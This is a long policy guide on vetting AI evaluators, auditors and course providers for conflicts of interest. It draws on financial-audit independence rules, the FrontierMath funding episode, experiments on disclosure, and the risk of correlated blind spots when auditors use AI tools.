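A form needs a definition of personal ties that people can apply easily. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, would have required fund members to disclose any romantic or sexual relationship with an applicant that was current or had ended within the past year, and to step aside from the decision. The fund works in a small community and wanted few conflicts to block grants, so it meant to compensate by disclosing generously. The AI evaluation field is about as small and may also need to accept more conflicts in exchange for fuller disclosure,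 though this relies heavily on readers knowing what to do with the information.

Donors can have indirect ties to a developer. METR cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) or at their direction. Its list of supporters includes individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic named among its investors in 2025. This tie is weak, since gifts from a firm's staff are not gifts from the firm, but a declaration form would not reveal it unless it asked about developers' investors as well as their employees.

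The form should ask about promises of silence, because they can bias what an assessor says even after every financial tie has ended. On leaving OpenAI, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, signed a release containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Barnes has since had legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and sold all of the OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, but selling them could not cancel the clause. Some agreements also forbid the signer to mention them, so the form should ask whether anything prevents a full answer to any of the other questions. If the person answers "yes", the vetter should stop and find out more, even if the person can't explain the answer.

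### How far back, how often, and who reads it

The look-back period is how long after a tie ends it must still be declared. The American health-research rule counts payments from the previous 12 months, while UK Biobank asks about grants from its funders over the previous two years. No standard period exists for AI assessors. Two years seems reasonable for payments and gifts, and a form could ask for every past job at a developer, because people already have their employment history to hand. Shares, options and promises of silence should be declared for as long as they last, since an option granted five years ago, for example, can still make its owner rich.

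Declarations need regular renewal because people forget forms they filled in once. Open Government Partnership's *IRM Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2017) applies to researchers who assess whether governments have kept their reform promises, a job much like an AI assessor's. They make a declaration every year, and a change in their circumstances triggers a further review. The *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, adds a yearly spoken summary of the rules, after which directors and employees sign a statement. For changes between the annual forms, a deadline in days is better than "promptly". Apart Research (2025), an AI-safety organisation, gives managers 48 hours to disclose a romantic relationship with someone who reports to them. Two days would be strict for a change in a relative's shareholding, but about right for an approach about a job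 from a developer whose model the evaluator is testing that week.

Whoever reads the form has to be able to act on it. At MIT, a conflict-of-interest officer handles ordinary cases, and complex ones can go to the head of the researcher's department or the dean. A non-profit with 40 staff has no equivalent of a dean, and its managers may be close friends of the people whose forms they read. A board member or an outside lawyer could read the forms of senior staff. Nobody should decide on their own form.

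Secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to identify. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to METR's funding and relationships with developers as well as to technical secrets. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but a colleague cannot volunteer a conflict with a project whose subject is hidden, and the officer who reads the forms may not know the subject either. The simplest remedy is for everyone to declare their ties to all the leading developers in advance, and for one person with access to both the forms and the codenames to check one against the other before work starts.

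### What to publish

Readers of an assessment need to know the organisation's ties to the developer, any personal ties that remain on the team, and what the organisation did about them, but they do not need the whole form. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), explains that knowing how the evaluator is related to the developer lets a reader decide whether the result needs a further independent test.

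Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires the think tank's scholars to list relevant outside activities that need approval on their public pages within 30 days of starting them. Scholars should ordinarily leave these listings up for at least a year after the activities end, and should also mention an activity in any publication to which it is directly relevant. Other institutions disclose such information only on request. Frederick National Laboratory, an American cancer-research centre, promises to answer requests about its investigators' financial conflicts within five business days. The Brookings method is likely to reach more readers, because people have to suspect a conflict before they ask about it.

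Publishing declarations reduces privacy, especially for relatives and former partners who did not choose to work in AI evaluation. *Audit Cards* suggests that assessors could disclose their backgrounds in anonymous, aggregated form. For instance, a report could state that two of its seven evaluators had worked for the developer within the past three years and that neither kept any shares. This would be enough for most readers, but it would not keep anyone anonymous on a team of two.

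A report should also include declarations that list no interests. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the assessor checked for conflicts and found none or never asked.

### Checking the answers

Most errors in declarations are probably memory lapses, but a vetter cannot know that without checking. Some entries are easy to check against public records. Company registers and securities filings list directors and large shareholders, archived staff pages show who worked where, and acknowledgements in research papers often name funders. American non-profits' tax returns are public, though the public copies usually leave out donors' names.

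Public records rarely show the interests that matter most in AI, such as a former employee's options in a private developer, a conversation about a job, or a friendship. The developer's own records would show the options and the job conversation, so the vetter could ask the developer to list its payments, credits, shares and recruitment contacts for each person on the team, then compare that list with their declarations. In the United States, drug and device makers must report most payments to doctors, and the government publishes these reports in a database called Open Payments, so anyone can compare them with what a doctor has declared. AI developers appear to have no such duty.

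Vetters can also consult outsiders. Before it hires a researcher, the Open Government Partnership checks applicants with governments and other informed people, and if two are equally qualified, it prefers the one with the more independent profile. But a government may describe a harsh critic as biased, and a developer could say the same of a harsh evaluator. The vetter should therefore ask a developer for dates and amounts rather than its opinion of the assessor.

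When a record and a declaration disagree, the person concerned should have a chance to explain before anyone draws conclusions, because the record may be out of date. Repeated omissions that all favour the same developer are more concerning.

### The published policies of three evaluators

SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and has set out how it applies the standard. The requirements cover areas such as access, conflicts of interest and analytic autonomy. On conflicts of interest, SecureBio commits to disclosing in every public report any funding it received for the assessment, or that it received none. It also discloses other potential conflicts relevant to the work. METR and Apollo Research have published their own rules, and the three organisations take different positions on payment.

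| | METR | SecureBio | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | Refuses them | Asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others | Generally asks for a market price |
| Other support | Refuses gifts from frontier-company staff but uses free tokens | Allows developers no financial or organisational control over its research | Refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, outside the evaluation contract |
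| Remaining conflicts | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Discloses those relevant to the assessment | Removes anyone with a financial interest from that evaluation |

METR's refusal of fees looks the strictest, but companies can still withdraw the free tokens they give it. SecureBio accepts payment only for its costs, so it has no profit to lose, provided those costs don't come to include salaries it would otherwise struggle to pay. Apollo takes the most money from the companies it evaluates, but its rule for individuals is the clearest of the three. METR's wording ("where possible") and SecureBio's ("relevant") leave the decision to each organisation's judgement.

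A vetter should also check when a policy last changed. In an earlier fundraising post, *FYI*, METR was open to donations from developers' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That rule would have let METR depend very heavily on people whose wealth was tied to the companies it assessed. METR has since ruled out these donations entirely. The change was an improvement, but "METR's policy" could now refer to either of two very different rules, so a vetter should judge each report by the rule in force when it was written. SecureBio has promised a time-stamped log of changes to its principles, which would prevent that confusion.

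### FrontierMath

The best-known failure of disclosure in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems used to compare models) that the research non-profit Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of new, very difficult problems for it, and the models of the day could solve fewer than 2% of them.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of math problems, but most readers and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the problems, until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a large jump. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not add that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions.

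The rest came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

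Later that month Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December result is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model on an earlier set of problems and had probably allowed it more computing time.

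The harm was that people made decisions without facts that would have mattered to them. Some mathematicians might have declined to write problems for OpenAI, and readers in December might have treated a 25% score with more caution if they had known the company held the answers. No one has shown that the funding changed any problem or score.

A question about funding would have revealed only part of this. The form also has to cover who can see the test material and whether any contract restricts disclosure. Temporary secrecy can be legitimate, as when METR withholds the name of a developer whose model is still unreleased. But Epoch published the benchmark while its funder was still secret, so readers lacked the information they needed to judge the result. An assessor who cannot yet name a funder can usually wait to publish.

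### What disclosure does to advice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. They asked students to guess the value of jars full of coins. Each guesser saw a jar briefly from a distance and received advice from another student, who had examined it closely. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was too high. Guessers learned about this second incentive only in some cases.

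Advisers who benefited from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 when the incentive was secret and about $24 when the guesser knew of it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed roughly $18 on average, compared with $17 for those who did not know about the conflict, and earned less money.

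Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why advice can become more biased after disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has had fair warning. The same researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), this time with estimates of house prices.

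In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would seem like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. This pressure probably has little effect on strangers who read a published report, but it could easily affect a manager who receives a declaration in person from a well-known evaluator. That is a good reason to have another person collect the forms and to make the decision later.

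These experiments do not apply directly to AI assessment. The advisers in the coin experiment were students with no professional reputation, and nobody could replace them or check their work. Professional culture also seems to matter. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first. AI evaluation is a young field, and nobody knows whether its norms are strong enough to have that effect.

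Disclosure also works differently when people can still avoid or give up a financial tie. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and so gave better advice. Evaluators who know that next month's report will list any shares they hold in a developer have a similar reason to sell those shares or not buy them at all.

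The timing of a declaration therefore matters. If it first appears in the finished report, readers can only discount the findings, and the coin experiment suggests that they will discount them too little. If it arrives before the assessor is hired, the vetter can ask the person to sell the shares or can choose someone else. Disclosure also does not address some threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside developers, treats disclosure as a way to make possible bias visible and easier to manage, and relies on rotating the evaluators to deal with the sympathy that grows over repeated visits.

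## Deciding which ties disqualify an assessor

After collecting the declarations, the vetter has to decide which ties disqualify an assessor and which can be managed with safeguards. Financial auditing has far more detailed rules for this than AI does, and most proposals for AI borrow from them.

In the United States, auditors of listed companies must meet *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. ACCA, a large accountancy body, includes the international code written by IESBA in its rulebook, *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). The European Union has an audit directive, whose current text is on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of laws. A 2014 EU regulation, also on EUR-Lex, sets stricter rules for auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed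 companies, banks and insurers.

Most of these rules are for audits of company accounts. The international code has a separate part for other kinds of assurance, so even an accounting firm cannot assume that the percentages below apply to its AI work. A vetter who borrows these percentages can reasonably adjust them, as long as readers can see how.

All these rules combine fixed prohibitions with a general test of what a reasonable, informed outsider would conclude. The prohibitions prevent arguments, since an auditor who owns shares in a client cannot argue that the holding is too small to matter. The general test covers ties that nobody thought to list, such as free use of a developer's models. When the SEC applies this test, it looks first at whether a tie gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor check its own work, or makes the auditor the client's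 manager, employee or advocate.

### Shares in the developer

An auditor who owns shares in a client has a reason to fear a critical report, because it could lower their value. Under the SEC's rule, a direct investment of any size disqualifies an auditor. The ban covers the audit firm, everyone on the audit team, the managers above them up to the chief executive, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and all these people's spouses and dependants. The code in ACCA's rulebook covers much the same group.

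The rules allow time to end ties that an assessor didn't choose. Under the American rule, someone who inherits shares in a client has up to 30 days to get rid of them, counted from when they know about the shares and can sell. The EU directive gives audit firms up to three months to end ties that arise because a client has merged with another company. An AI evaluator might need this allowance if a developer it was assessing merged with a company whose shares the evaluator already owned.

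Brundage and colleagues propose a looser rule for AI, because many experts on the leading models own shares in the companies that build them. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the developer and disclose any indirect ones. Everyone else on the audit would only have to disclose their shares. The EU directive bars anyone who directly owns a client's shares, including outside contractors, from taking part in the audit or influencing its outcome.

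The looser rule is weak because a lead auditor usually relies on other people to run the tests and interpret the results. An evaluator with $2 million in shares could dismiss a worrying result as a fluke before the lead auditor saw it. A vetter could extend the ban to everyone who chooses tests, interprets results or writes conclusions, and let disclosure suffice only for people who supply narrow technical help.

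Index funds are much less of a problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that many leading AI companies are in stock indices, so anyone with a broad fund owns a little of them. Both the SEC's rule and the EU directive generally exempt diversified funds because the amounts at stake are small. An evaluator with $50,000 in a fund with 2% of its money in a developer has $1,000 at stake and would lose $100 if the developer's value fell by a tenth. The evaluator with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000.

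The exemption does not cover every fund. The SEC's rule treats a holding in an undiversified fund as a direct investment in the client if the fund has at least 20% of its money in the client. A private fund that exists only to hold one developer's shares would easily exceed that threshold.

Former employees of private developers have a harder problem because they often cannot sell their shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that staff usually have to wait before they can cash out. The 30-day allowance covers gifts, inheritances and some relatives' workplace shares, but not shares an auditor earned in an earlier job. A financial auditor in this position has to stay off the audit until they no longer hold the shares.

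When an evaluator owns shares in a developer and cannot yet sell them, most remedies have drawbacks. An evaluator who promises to sell at the next opportunity still benefits from good news just before the sale. A binding pledge to give the shares to charity removes the personal profit, but the evaluator may still want the charity to receive more. Moving the evaluator to an audit of a rival developer could reverse the bias, because a harsh report on the rival might make the shares more valuable. Giving up the shares would work, but that is a lot to ask of someone who has most of their savings in them. The safest course is usually to keep the evaluator out of judgements about the developer and its close rivals until the shares can be sold.

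The SEC's rule also disqualifies an audit firm if the client has invested in it. A similar rule for AI would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, which has invested in it, but would not cover Goodfire's work for OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. The vetter would have to apply the general test to that work.

### Dependence on one client's fees

IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) treats heavy dependence on one client's fees as both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat. The international code and the EU regulation on EUR-Lex set these limits:

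| Rule | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| International code, public-interest clients | 15% of the firm's fees, two years running | The firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it signs, and must leave after five years |
| International code, other clients | 30%, five years running | The firm must consider an outside review of the fifth year's audit, before or after signing |
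| EU regulation, public-interest clients | 15%, three years running | The firm must tell the client's audit committee, which considers an outside review and later decides whether the firm may stay for up to two more years |

The SEC's rule has no fixed percentage, so fee dependence falls under its general test. None of the percentages in the table disqualifies an auditor straight away. Exceeding one usually means that an outsider checks the work, and the auditor has to leave only if the dependence lasts for years.

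Limiting an assessor to 10% or 15% of its income from any one client is hard in AI because there are so few leading developers. Executives of six companies signed the September 2026 pledge to work with an outside assessor. An assessor that audited all six for equal fees and had no other income would get 16.7% from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need seven equal clients to keep each one below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. Working for so many competitors could also make developers worry about secrets leaking from one to another, as Brundage and colleagues mention.

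They suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and that assessors could stay under it more easily if they also worked for other kinds of clients. An assessor with three leading developers as clients could keep each at 15% of its income if it earned the other 55% elsewhere. This favours large consultancies, for which even an expensive AI audit is a tiny share of revenue. But a consultancy's AI-safety office could get almost all its income from one developer even if that developer provides little of the whole company's revenue. IESBA therefore also asks how much a single partner or office depends on the client.

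A 25% limit, with an outside review of every audit above it, would probably do more good than a 15% limit from which nearly everyone needed an exemption. In financial auditing, the code in ACCA's rulebook lets an auditor stay beyond the fifth year for a compelling public-interest reason, such as a lack of viable alternatives. A regulator or professional body must agree, and an outside accountant must review each later audit before the firm signs it. Auditors of leading AI developers have no such regulator or professional body yet. Until they do, an assessor that claims there is no alternative should at least have another organisation confirm it.

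### Fees that depend on the findings

All these rules forbid auditors from charging contingent fees, which depend on what the audit finds. The SEC's ban covers every product or service the auditor sells to the client during the engagement. The international code bans contingent fees for audits, and for some other services when the fee is large enough to matter to the firm or depends on a judgement in the audit.

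The ban on contingent fees is the easiest rule to apply to AI, because it excludes nobody with useful expertise. The vetter mainly has to look for disguised contingent fees, such as a bonus if the model is released on schedule, or payment in the developer's shares. Late payment can have a similar effect. IESBA generally expects an auditor to collect its fees before it issues the report. Otherwise, a developer that has read a critical draft could delay payment.

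### Consulting and self-review

An auditor that also consults for a client has more fees to lose and may end up judging its own advice. The SEC's rule addresses both problems by barring auditors from providing certain services to clients, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, managing the business, recruiting executives and acting as the client's expert in lawsuits. Neither the SEC nor the international code lets firms reward the partners in charge of an audit for selling the client other services.

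The EU regulation on EUR-Lex has a similar list. It also caps fees for permitted consulting at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If audits had brought in an average of $1 million a year, the firm could earn at most $700,000 from other services.

The EU list bars auditors from designing or implementing a client's risk-management procedures for financial information, work that closely resembles AI-safety consulting. An auditor's international network can still provide some of the listed services to a client's subsidiaries outside the EU if it applies safeguards, but under the regulation no safeguard can make this work acceptable. The equivalent in AI would be writing a developer's safety policy, building its safeguards or designing the tests it uses to decide whether to release a model.

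Unpaid advice can cause self-review too, but the size of the problem depends on who gave it. If an auditor advised the developer in an earlier job, the firm can leave that person off the team, but changing the team may not be enough if the firm gave the advice. For clients that are not public-interest entities, the code in ACCA's rulebook often allows a firm to do both the consulting and the audit if it uses different staff for each. For public-interest entities, it generally bars the whole firm from services that might lead to self-review. Leading AI developers are closer to public-interest entities, since their mistakes could harm many people who never chose to deal with them.

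A strict ban could prevent useful conversations, because developers want to know how to fix the problems that assessors find. A workable compromise is to let an assessor explain what failed and why, but not design the replacement. For example, an assessor could report that a filter misses requests in certain languages and leave the developer or another consultant to build a better one.

### Cooling-off periods

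People who move from a developer to an assessor may be loyal to old colleagues or reluctant to criticise their own past work. The SEC's rule bars a client's former employees from taking part in or influencing an audit of any period in which they worked there. It sets no fixed waiting period. Someone who left in June 2026 could not help audit the client's 2026 accounts but could work on those for 2027.

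That approach does not fully suit AI assessments, because AI models and policies are not tied to financial years. A developer might still be using a safeguard that a former employee built three years earlier. It would make more sense to bar former employees from assessing anything they worked on for as long as the developer uses it, and to require a minimum gap before they assess the developer at all. Twelve months, the period in California's new rules, seems reasonable.

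Moves from auditor to client are also a concern, because an auditor who hopes for a job may avoid upsetting a future employer. The EU directive on EUR-Lex bars the person in charge of an audit from becoming a senior manager or board member of the client for one year afterwards, or two years if the client is a public-interest entity. The SEC's rule generally requires a gap of about a year before a member of the audit team takes a job with influence over the client's accounts. If the client hires someone too soon, the audit firm loses its independence, so the client has a reason to wait. This incentive matters for AI because California, home to several leading developers, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining another company.

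Both rules apply only to senior or sensitive jobs. In AI that may be too narrow, since an ordinary research job at a leading developer can offer enough pay and shares to tempt an evaluator from a non-profit. But a two-year ban on every job at every developer an evaluator had tested would discourage good people from becoming evaluators. As a fair compromise, the ban might cover any job at the developer for people who led the assessment or wrote its conclusions, and only safety and release-decision jobs for the other evaluators.

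The risk begins while staff are still negotiating a job with a client. The SEC expects the largest audit firms to make staff report these negotiations promptly, to take those staff off the audit immediately, and to review the work they have already done. Even a small AI assessor could do this, since doing so requires only a clear instruction and a colleague to check the work.

### Rotating people and firms

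Rotation is meant to stop auditors from becoming too friendly with a client. Under the SEC's rule, the lead partner must leave an audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, but the firm doesn't have to rotate. The EU's audit regulation allows key partners up to seven years, followed by a three-year gap. It also requires public-interest entities to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can extend this to 20 years if the client holds a public tender, or 24 if two or more firms audit it jointly.

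A ten-year limit would have little effect in AI evaluation, where many of the organisations are younger than that. Evaluators who work inside a developer may also form friendships there within months. A limit of two or three years for the lead evaluator seems more suitable. The EU regulation requires firms to rotate senior staff gradually, and a similar rule would help an AI assessor keep some knowledge of the developer's systems.

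Changing the whole firm is harder when there are few firms to choose from. Koivula and Tlaie still want assessors who work with a single developer to rotate after a set period, and point to similar requirements for British listed companies and German vehicle inspectors. Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough. In Gujarat, plants had to change audit firms after three years, but false reports were still common.

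American rules offer small firms an alternative to rotation. The SEC exempts a firm with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients, provided that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies, reviews each affected audit at least every three years. Many AI assessors are small enough to need a similar exemption, but they have no equivalent of the PCAOB to review their work.

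### Too few experts

These rules, applied strictly, could exclude most of the people who know how to audit a leading AI developer. Much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the developers, so the people who have it are usually current or former employees, who often hold shares. A team without them might satisfy every independence rule and still miss a serious problem because nobody knew where to look. Brundage and colleagues accept some exceptions mainly because they worry about this.

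One argument for strict rules is that exceptions tend to spread. If a shortage of experts justifies one shareholder on the team, it can justify four, and the team may still call itself independent in its report. Most readers cannot judge the technical work, so they rely on that word more than an expert would. Strict rules would also give people more reason to sell their shares and encourage assessors to train people from outside the developers. But training takes time, and developers are releasing powerful models now.

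Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees as subcontractors with a very specific technical task, instead of as lead auditors, and prominently explaining any such exception. For example, a former employee could show the team how a developer's internal logs work without deciding whether the logs reveal a problem. This lets the team use much of the person's knowledge while limiting their influence.

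The arrangement could become a pretence, with the subcontractor doing all the real work behind a lead auditor who has no ties. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that it exists under any conflict rule. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better financial audits. A vetter could also ask for a list of who made each important judgement.

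If a team can't meet the chosen rules even with such exceptions, its work may still be worth publishing. The team should call the work an external assessment rather than an independent one, and state the remaining ties.

### Tools that run on the developer's model

Assessors increasingly use AI models to search records, write tests and grade answers. If they use the model they are auditing, or a close relative, the tool may have the same blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) calls freedom from this problem "substrate independence". The substrate includes the underlying model, the data used to align it, its tools and filters, and the computers it runs on.

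Suppose the developer's system and the auditor's tool each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The chance that both miss the fault is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and the misses are unrelated, both tools miss the fault 4% of the time. This rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1 it is 20%, the same as for one tool alone, so the auditor's tool adds nothing.

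Using more copies of the tool hardly helps. If the correlation between them is 0.5, ten AI auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, so judges from different model families are not necessarily independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations of how many faults an audit would miss depend on assumed values, so the results are more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

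A vetter should ask which models the assessor's tools use and who hosts them. If the developer being assessed hosts them, it might be able to see what the assessor is looking for. For the most important checks, the assessor should use another developer's model or, better, have a person repeat them by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm is about to audit a developer's safety policy. The firm earns $8 million a year, including $1.4 million (17.5%) from this developer. The developer also gives the firm free use of its models, worth $2 million at list price.

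IESBA defines audit fees to include "other types of remuneration", which supports counting the free computing, although the definition doesn't mention it. Its value has to be added to both the amount from the developer and the firm's total income. Adding it only to the amount from the developer would give a misleading 42.5% as the developer's share of the firm's income.

| How the vetter counts the free use | From the developer | Firm's total | Dependence |
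|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $1.4 million | $8 million | 17.5% |
| At full list price | $3.4 million | $10 million | 34% |
| Only $1 million, because the other half goes on testing this developer's models | $2.4 million | $9 million | 26.7% |
| Only $500,000, because that is all the firm would have bought | $1.9 million | $8.5 million | 22.4% |

The third row is probably the fairest if the firm's records support it. Access to the model under audit is like an accountant's access to a client's books, which nobody counts as pay, but free use for the firm's other research is a benefit. The list-price figure is still worth publishing because it is the easiest to check and the hardest to manipulate.

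Every row is above 15%, and the second is also above the 30% limit for less prominent clients. This would not disqualify a financial auditor in the first year, so the vetter could let the audit go ahead if another organisation reviewed it before publication and the report disclosed the fees and the free use. The firm should also reduce its dependence. Giving up the free use it did not need for the audit would bring the figure back to 17.5%, and about $1.3 million of new income from other clients would then lower it to 15%. If the firm kept all the free use and counted it at list price, it would need a total income of about $22.7 million to reach 15%.

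The four people on the proposed team need separate decisions.

- **The former employee with shares** left the developer eight months ago. The shares alone rule out any role in judging the policy, and selling them would not be enough, because fewer than 12 months have passed. Following Brundage and colleagues, the firm could use this person for a narrow technical task and disclose it. The EU's rules for financial auditors would not allow even that while the person still owned the shares.
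- **The index-fund holder** can stay, and could lead the audit. The vetter only needs to check that the fund is diversified.
- **The former adviser on the safety policy** has to leave the team, since the policy is what the firm is auditing. Waiting a year would not help if the developer was still using the same policy. If the adviser did the work while at this firm, the vetter should find another firm.
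- **The person negotiating a job** must come off the audit today, and a colleague should recheck any work they have done. They should not return to this audit if the talks fail, because they may be hoping for another offer or resent the rejection.

That leaves one person who can work on the audit without restrictions. The firm would have to bring in more people before starting, or the developer would have to wait or hire someone else.

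## Vetting trainers and course providers

A conflict of interest can do more damage in a trainer than in an auditor, because it can influence every assessment the trainer's students go on to make, not just one report. A course also produces no single finding that an outsider could check. Unlike the engineers who re-checked chimneys in Gujarat, a reviewer of a course has to judge what the trainer included and left out, and competent people disagree about that even without a conflict of interest.

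The bias can slant the syllabus, so that a course spends a week on how criminals might misuse AI and an hour on how developers might mislead their auditors. It can also favour a product or method, as when a trainer who sells a testing tool teaches students to treat its output as the normal form of evidence. A course can also become a recruiting channel, which does harm even if every lecture is fair, because students who hope to work for a developer have a reason to withhold criticism.

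### Firms that teach, examine and audit

BABL AI is a well-documented example of a firm that sells both training and audits. It has audited and certified AI systems since 2018 and also sells consulting and online courses, according to Werner's *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025). Its founder and chief executive, Shea Brown, teaches its auditor programme. To earn the full certification, students must complete five of the firm's courses, pass a project and an exam, and sign a code of conduct. BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* describes the training as a foundation for learning on the job, at BABL AI or at other audit firms.

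The firm therefore earns money from students and might later hire some of them. Other students will work for companies that buy audits, and BABL AI will be the auditor they know best. Brown is also a board member of ForHumanity, which certifies auditors, and a founding member of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The association's members can get discounts on BABL AI's courses, and the association is developing a way to recognise training. If it recognised BABL AI's programme, Brown would have a role on both sides of the decision.

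None of this shows that the courses are slanted, and BABL AI has published some safeguards. *BABL AI*, a case study on the British government's website, says that the firm's auditors follow ForHumanity's code of ethics and ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. BABL AI's *Algorithm Auditing & Assurance* course covers independence requirements and includes a seven-minute lesson on independence at the firm itself. According to the programme page, graduates will still need supervision from more experienced auditors. These safeguards mostly concern audits, so a hirer would still need to ask how the firm keeps its commercial interests out of the syllabus.

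A trainer's favoured method can be hard to judge, and ISAE 3000 is a good example. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the field should build on this standard instead of inventing new independence rules, and notes that BABL AI lobbied the European Commission to use it. Brown may well be right, and the essay also names two rival credentials, which someone interested only in making a sale would probably have left out. But a student who learned auditing only from BABL AI might not hear the best case for another approach.

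Other providers combine some of these roles. BSI, the British standards organisation, awards its own certificate to people who complete its course for lead auditors of AI management systems, and also certifies companies' management systems. A training catalogue from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists a similar course that combines lectures, an exam and certification.

### Courses tied to developers

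Developers also train people directly. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays researchers to work on AI safety, mentored by its staff, and has later hired some of the fellows. In 2025, OpenAI announced certificates in AI skills. Both can be useful, and students can easily see who is behind them. Ties to a developer are harder to spot when an independent school takes the developer's money or borrows its staff.

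| Tie | What could go wrong | What the hirer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, its staff or its investors fund the course | The provider avoids topics that would embarrass the funder | Who can stop the money, and who approved the syllabus? |
| A developer employs the teacher | The teacher presents the employer's practice as the standard | Which sessions cover the employer's models or policies? |
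| A vendor issues its own certificate | Students learn a product and believe they have learned a field | How much of the exam would still make sense with a rival's product? |
| The provider also sells audits or tools | The course works as advertising | Does the provider earn anything if students later buy from it or go to work for it? |

### The rules for medical courses

American doctors have to keep studying throughout their careers, and drug companies want to teach them. ACCME accredits organisations that teach doctors, and its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) are probably the most developed rules for preventing a trainer's commercial ties from influencing the teaching. Eight accrediting bodies across the health professions have adopted them.

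ACCME will not accredit companies whose main business is making or selling healthcare products for patients, which it calls "ineligible companies." It won't accredit their subsidiaries either, whatever barriers the parent company sets up. Owners and employees of ineligible companies may not plan or teach an accredited course, but there are exceptions for employees. An employee may take part if the content is unrelated to the company's products, if it covers only basic science or research methods and includes no recommendations about care, or if the employee only shows people how to use a medical device safely and does not advise them on whether to use it.

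Under ACCME's *Standard 3*, someone who holds shares in a private company counts as an owner and is excluded. Shares in a listed company, or stock options, count instead as a financial relationship that the provider must deal with. This rule is easy to apply but a little arbitrary, since options in a fast-growing private company can be worth far more than a few of its shares.

Everyone else who can affect the content, including speakers, planners, reviewers and staff, has to report all their financial relationships with ineligible companies over the previous 24 months, however small. In 2020, ACCME doubled the period from 12 months but stopped asking about spouses and partners because of privacy concerns. The provider must then decide which relationships are relevant, rather than leave that decision to the person who has them.

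The provider has to mitigate each relevant relationship before the person starts work, and record how it did so. The right step depends on the person's role. Someone who chooses topics and speakers can bias a course before the speakers write their slides, so reviewing the slides would come too late. ACCME also does not consider it sufficient to monitor a talk for bias as it happens.

Before the course begins, the provider must tell learners who has relevant relationships, with which companies and of what kind, or that there are none. It does not have to state amounts, because ACCME considers that any amount gives a person a reason to protect the relationship. The provider must also tell learners that it has mitigated all the relevant relationships. This assurance could do harm, because learners can't check it and it may lead them to stop discounting what they hear.

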